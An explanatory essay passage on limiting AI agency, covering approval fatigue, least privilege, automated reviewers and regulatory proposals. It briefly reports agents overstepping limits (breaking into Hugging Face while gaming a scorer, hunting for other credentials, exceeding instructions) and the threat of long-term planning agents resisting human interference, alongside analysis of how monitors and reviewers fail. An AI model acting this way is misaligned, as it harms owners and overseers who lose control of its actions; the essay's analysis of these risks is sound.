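Some of the year's scientific results needed very little agency. Anthropic (2026) describes work in theoretical physics, published in February, in which physicists chose the problem and a model found a simpler formula that made further calculations possible. The think tank IFP describes models trained on scientific data that find patterns too complex for traditional methods. They can guide experiments without choosing or running them, although some automated research platforms now use such models too.

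The Navier–Stokes run used far more autonomy and goal-directedness, though hardly any outside affordances. A less agentic system might have managed something similar. A scaffold could use a Predictor to estimate which proof steps were promising, test them with a proof checker and continue from the best. It would still have the goal of finding a proof, but people could read that goal in the code. Nobody has shown that this would work equally well.

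Mathematics suits this approach because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to it. But a clear test of success isn't enough to make agents safe. OpenAI's security tests had one too, and the agents still broke into Hugging Face while trying to fool the scorer. A developer who lets agents work alone on proofs should therefore make sure they can't access the proof checker's software or anything else outside the task.

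Medical research is harder to do in a sealed environment, because someone has to test the ideas on cells, animals or patients. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas checks in mathematics are nearly free. Laboratories have confirmed some findings by AI systems, but Zitnik says the evidence for the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

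Bengio and colleagues argue that even this cycle doesn't need an agent, because a system can choose experiments by calculating how much each would reveal. Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. In one experiment, the first theory predicts a 90% chance of a positive result and the second predicts 10%. In another, they predict 60% and 50%. The first experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and the second only 0.007. A system that only maximised information might choose a dangerous experiment, such as infecting volunteers, or tamper with the source of its data, so under the proposal a guardrail checks the experiments and people carry them out.

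Zitnik likewise wants scientists to choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps track of how each result bears on each hypothesis. Human review adds little time here, since an hour of it makes a three-week experiment about 0.2% longer. But if an agent can repair a flaw in a hospital's software in ten minutes, an hour of review makes the repair take seven times as long, and an attacker may exploit the flaw in the meantime.

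## Incentives to grant agency and rules that limit it

Because human review takes time, owners who skip it can gain an advantage over those who don't. Any limit on agency therefore has to withstand pressure from people who would profit by dropping it.

### Why tools tend to become agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this pressure would defeat proposals such as Karnofsky's tool AI. The economic half of the argument is that people want results more than advice, and an agent delivers results without having to wait for a person.

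Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain how waiting for a person slows down an AI system. Under this law, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the time. Suppose a model writes a software repair in 10 minutes and an engineer checks it in another 10. A model ten times as fast cuts the total from 20 minutes to only 11, and the engineer's check takes 91% of that. Removing the check as well would cut the total to one minute. As models get faster, their owners can save a larger share of the time by removing the person.

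A person who checks a program's choices can eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, while later players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

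Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to study learns faster than one with a fixed set of data. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest of 1,000 doses at which a drug works, and every higher dose works too. The researcher would have to test nearly every dose if all the tests were chosen in advance, but could finish in 10 tests by trying the middle dose, using the result to rule out half the doses, and repeating with the rest. Gwern describes similar gains when AI systems choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. AlphaGo, for example, first learned from human games but became superhuman by playing against itself.

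Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. But the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it applies only to performance. An owner who can't verify an agent's goals has no guarantee that it will hold back when it should.

Much of what Gwern counts as agency here requires no more outside access than the agents in the Navier–Stokes run had. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text. Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for tool AI, because developers now rely on it to train models in mathematics and programming, and it can make models more goal-directed. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore applies mainly to limits on goal-directedness, and the economic argument applies to limits on affordances and autonomy.

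### Adoption and the cost of approval

Recent evidence supports the economic half of the argument. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) notes, in a report on managing the risks of agents, that OpenClaw, an agent people can run on their own computers, became the fastest-growing open-source project in history, followed by a second project, Claw-code.

Users also remove approval steps themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts.

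The evidence on productivity is weaker. Among business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check, people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes. But Anthropic sells the product, the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch, and the number of changes doesn't measure how useful they were.

Some people use AI because they fear falling behind. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, one participant said that anyone who didn't use AI tools would fall behind those who did. Another said that AI seemed to make work faster but that their own coding skills were getting rusty. Programmers who lose those skills also become worse at checking the AI's work, which strengthens the case for removing the human check, as happened in chess.

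However, participants in the same study watched the AI more or less closely depending on the stakes, their available time and their confidence in it. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Permissions and budgets

The most widely recommended limit on affordances is *least privilege*, an old principle of computer security that means giving a system only the access it needs for its current task. In the hospital, the agent that looks for flaws would get a read-only copy of the software. Only the agent that installs repairs would get a password. That password would be a *scoped credential*, which works on one system for one kind of action and expires when the job is done.

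A sandbox enforces these limits from outside the model. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent that can escape one restriction may use that escape to get around the other. OpenAI's Codex programming agent has no network access by default and can edit files only in its own workspace.

Without such barriers, an agent may find access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and files for other credentials. Limiting what one password allows does little good if the agent can read a file containing a more powerful one.

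Spending limits have a similar weakness if they apply only to individual payments. The online shop's scaffold refused any refund above £50. But 200 copies of the agent, each making 30 refunds an hour, can pay out £300,000 an hour without breaking that rule. The shop also needs a total budget that all the copies share, and software outside the agents' control has to enforce it.

Least privilege takes work, which gives owners a reason to neglect it. Each new tool may need its own settings, and Huawei's cloud business warns customers against granting permissions with a single click to save time. Tight permissions also leave an agent fewer alternatives when its first approach fails. The owner can let it ask for more access, but then someone has to judge each request.

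### Whether reviewers keep paying attention

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user wants to review. This is a sensible use of people's time, since they can correct reversible mistakes later, but it only works if they read the requests.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run a command, according to Anthropic, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Better evidence of carelessness comes from an experiment in which Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

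Professional review may suffer from the same problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed agents' code approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The paper attributes this mainly to habit, reasoning that a reviewer who had only gained trust would approve more but keep inspecting as carefully. That inference is shaky because better code also needs fewer comments, and the paper accepts that some of the decline may be rational.

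A company could test its reviewers by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many they catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends this, along with moving people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI so they keep their skills. It also recommends that nobody give an approval they would benefit from.

Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a reviewer who tires. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a day, 10 of them dangerous, and a filter can pick out 50 that include 8 of the dangerous ones. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. The reviewer would then catch about 1.4 dangerous actions on average by reviewing only the 50 selected actions,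 compared with about 0.6 by reviewing all 500 in random order.

Both results are bad enough that an owner shouldn't rely on approval alone at those rates. The filter also has to classify actions as risky or not, and people disagree about which ones are. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for the same paper reached only moderate agreement.

Adding agents makes the problem worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can produce more work than their overseers can properly check, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

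Fatigue doesn't affect an automated reviewer. The one in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decisions. It stops the agent and calls a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, which limits how many times the agent can try to get an action past it.

In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, an early version of the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. When the reviewer missed a case, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't replace careful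 human review where the stakes are high.

### Proposals to restrict development

Permissions and approvals limit an agent after someone has built it. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose stopping developers from building some agents at all. They focus on *long-term planning agents*, especially those that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. Such an agent, if it aims to maximise its reward, has a strong incentive to stop people from interfering when they might withhold that reward.

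An agent that behaves well in tests where it cannot escape might behave differently when it can, but testing it with a real chance of escape could be disastrous. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, describes this dilemma. The proposed rule would therefore prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

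The rule's weak point is deciding which agents it covers. METR's time horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how far ahead a system plans. A model can translate a huge program without any aim that outlasts the job, while another might pursue a ten-year aim in five-minute steps. A regulator would probably have to look at training, including how long after an action a system could still earn a reward for it.

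Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a broader set of rules in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. In the essay's appendixes, he divides AI systems into five tiers.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
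|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | A stronger safety case, with a kill switch that can't be removed |
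| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below an agreed level. A self-driving car is strong only in autonomy, and AlphaFold only in intelligence. A developer can avoid the strictest rules by leaving out one of the three properties, such as agency.

However, Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could *easily make* it carry out long tasks alone. All four of the hospital's deployments use the same model, so even the one that only answers questions might count as autonomous. This definition closes an obvious loophole, but it could also cover Scientist AI, since a short program could turn a good predictor into an agent. To qualify for the lighter rules, a developer would need to show that outsiders couldn't easily add autonomy.

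For systems strong in all three properties, the chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes strict, joint and several liability. The companies responsible would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, and a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. Suppose releasing an autonomous agent would earn a company an extra £10 million but carry a 1% chance of £5 billion in damage. If victims had to prove carelessness and had a 10% chance of succeeding, the company's expected cost would be £5 million, less than it would earn from the release. Under strict liability, it would be £50 million.

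That deterrent fails if the company can't pay. With only £500 million in assets, its expected cost under strict liability falls back to £5 million. Aguirre would therefore hold executives personally liable for gross negligence, and he accepts that preventing the largest harms also requires regulation.

The computing caps are a backstop. They would limit the total computation behind any output, including the model's training, to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and the speed at which the model runs to 10²⁰ operations per second. But the amount of computation doesn't measure agency. The caps would prohibit a Predictor with no goals if its training exceeded the limit, and only the other rules would cover a dangerous agent below it. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which is closer to the property that worries Cohen and colleagues.

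### What the law requires

No major AI law sets a general ceiling on how much agency a system may have. Regulators haven't adopted anything like Boddy and Joseph's proposed ceiling on a model's internal signals, and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

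| Law or framework | Main requirements | Does it cap agency? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk | Only in particular cases |
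| Singapore's framework for agents | Least privilege and human approval at important points | It recommends limits but doesn't impose them |

The state laws could still restrain agency indirectly. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that promised never to run an agent without a spending limit would have a legal reason to keep its promise. But the law doesn't require the company to make that promise. Regulators can also learn from incident reports which permissions cause trouble, though only after something has gone wrong.

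The EU AI Act comes closer to limiting autonomy. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to let people disregard or reverse an output and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system can comply and still work alone for hours. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, however, two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

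Guidance for agents is more specific than the laws, but it isn't binding. China's industry ministry, for example, recommends that agents never have administrator privileges. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says governments are beginning to agree on least privilege, but that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation". Its report leaves out agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but pursue the wrong goals, the case that most worries Cohen and colleagues.

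### Competition, enforcement and lost benefits

A company that limits its agents may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both review their agents' work and 8 if neither does. If only one drops review, it earns 12 and the other earns 6. Each firm earns more by dropping review whatever the other does, but when both drop it, both earn less than if they had kept it. With a fine of 3 for dropping review, a firm would earn 9 if it dropped review alone and 5 if both did, so both would keep reviewing and earn 10. But if the fine applied to only one firm, that firm would keep reviewing while the other dropped review, and it would earn 6.

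Competition is therefore a reason for common rules, but it also means rules in one country may push work to another. Aguirre replies in the chapter *Engineering the future* that a country wouldn't gain power by winning a race to superintelligence, because the system would take power for itself. A government that believed this would have reason to hold back even if its rivals didn't. The argument doesn't apply to the agents companies sell today, which usually benefit their owners, and it wouldn't persuade a government that trusts its own engineers to keep control. So Aguirre wants the United States and China to reach an agreement that each can verify.

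Enforcement is easiest where few companies are involved. Only a handful make the most advanced AI chips, and Aguirre would require those chips to stop working at scale unless a regulator regularly renewed permission. Each chip could also be restricted to connecting with a fixed list of others, which would limit cluster size. He admits that faster chips and better algorithms would weaken the caps. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a system that needed nine times the permitted amount today would fit under the cap in two years.

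Limits on permissions are harder to police, because anyone with their own copy of a model can change the scaffold. Banks and websites could help by dealing only with agents that have verifiable identification and proof of what their owners authorised. This wouldn't stop an agent that breaks into their systems, but would make it harder for an unidentified agent to open an account or hire someone.

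Of the objections to limiting agency, the loss of benefits involves the most direct harm to people. Aguirre concedes that some cures would take longer without the most powerful systems. He argues that people can wait until such systems are safe and that almost everyone would still benefit, whereas a catastrophe might be irreversible. But people who died during the wait would not benefit. Suppose a ten-year delay led to 5 million additional deaths a year. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Nobody knows the number of deaths or the reduction in risk well enough to settle the matter this way.

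How much benefit people give up also depends on which limit they choose. Banning the training of the most capable models could delay a new drug, but requiring people to run the trials would delay it much less, because patients need time to respond to a treatment whoever or whatever designed it. A hospital under cyberattack might reasonably let an agent disconnect an infected computer at once, since staff can reconnect it later, but require approval before the agent deletes anything.
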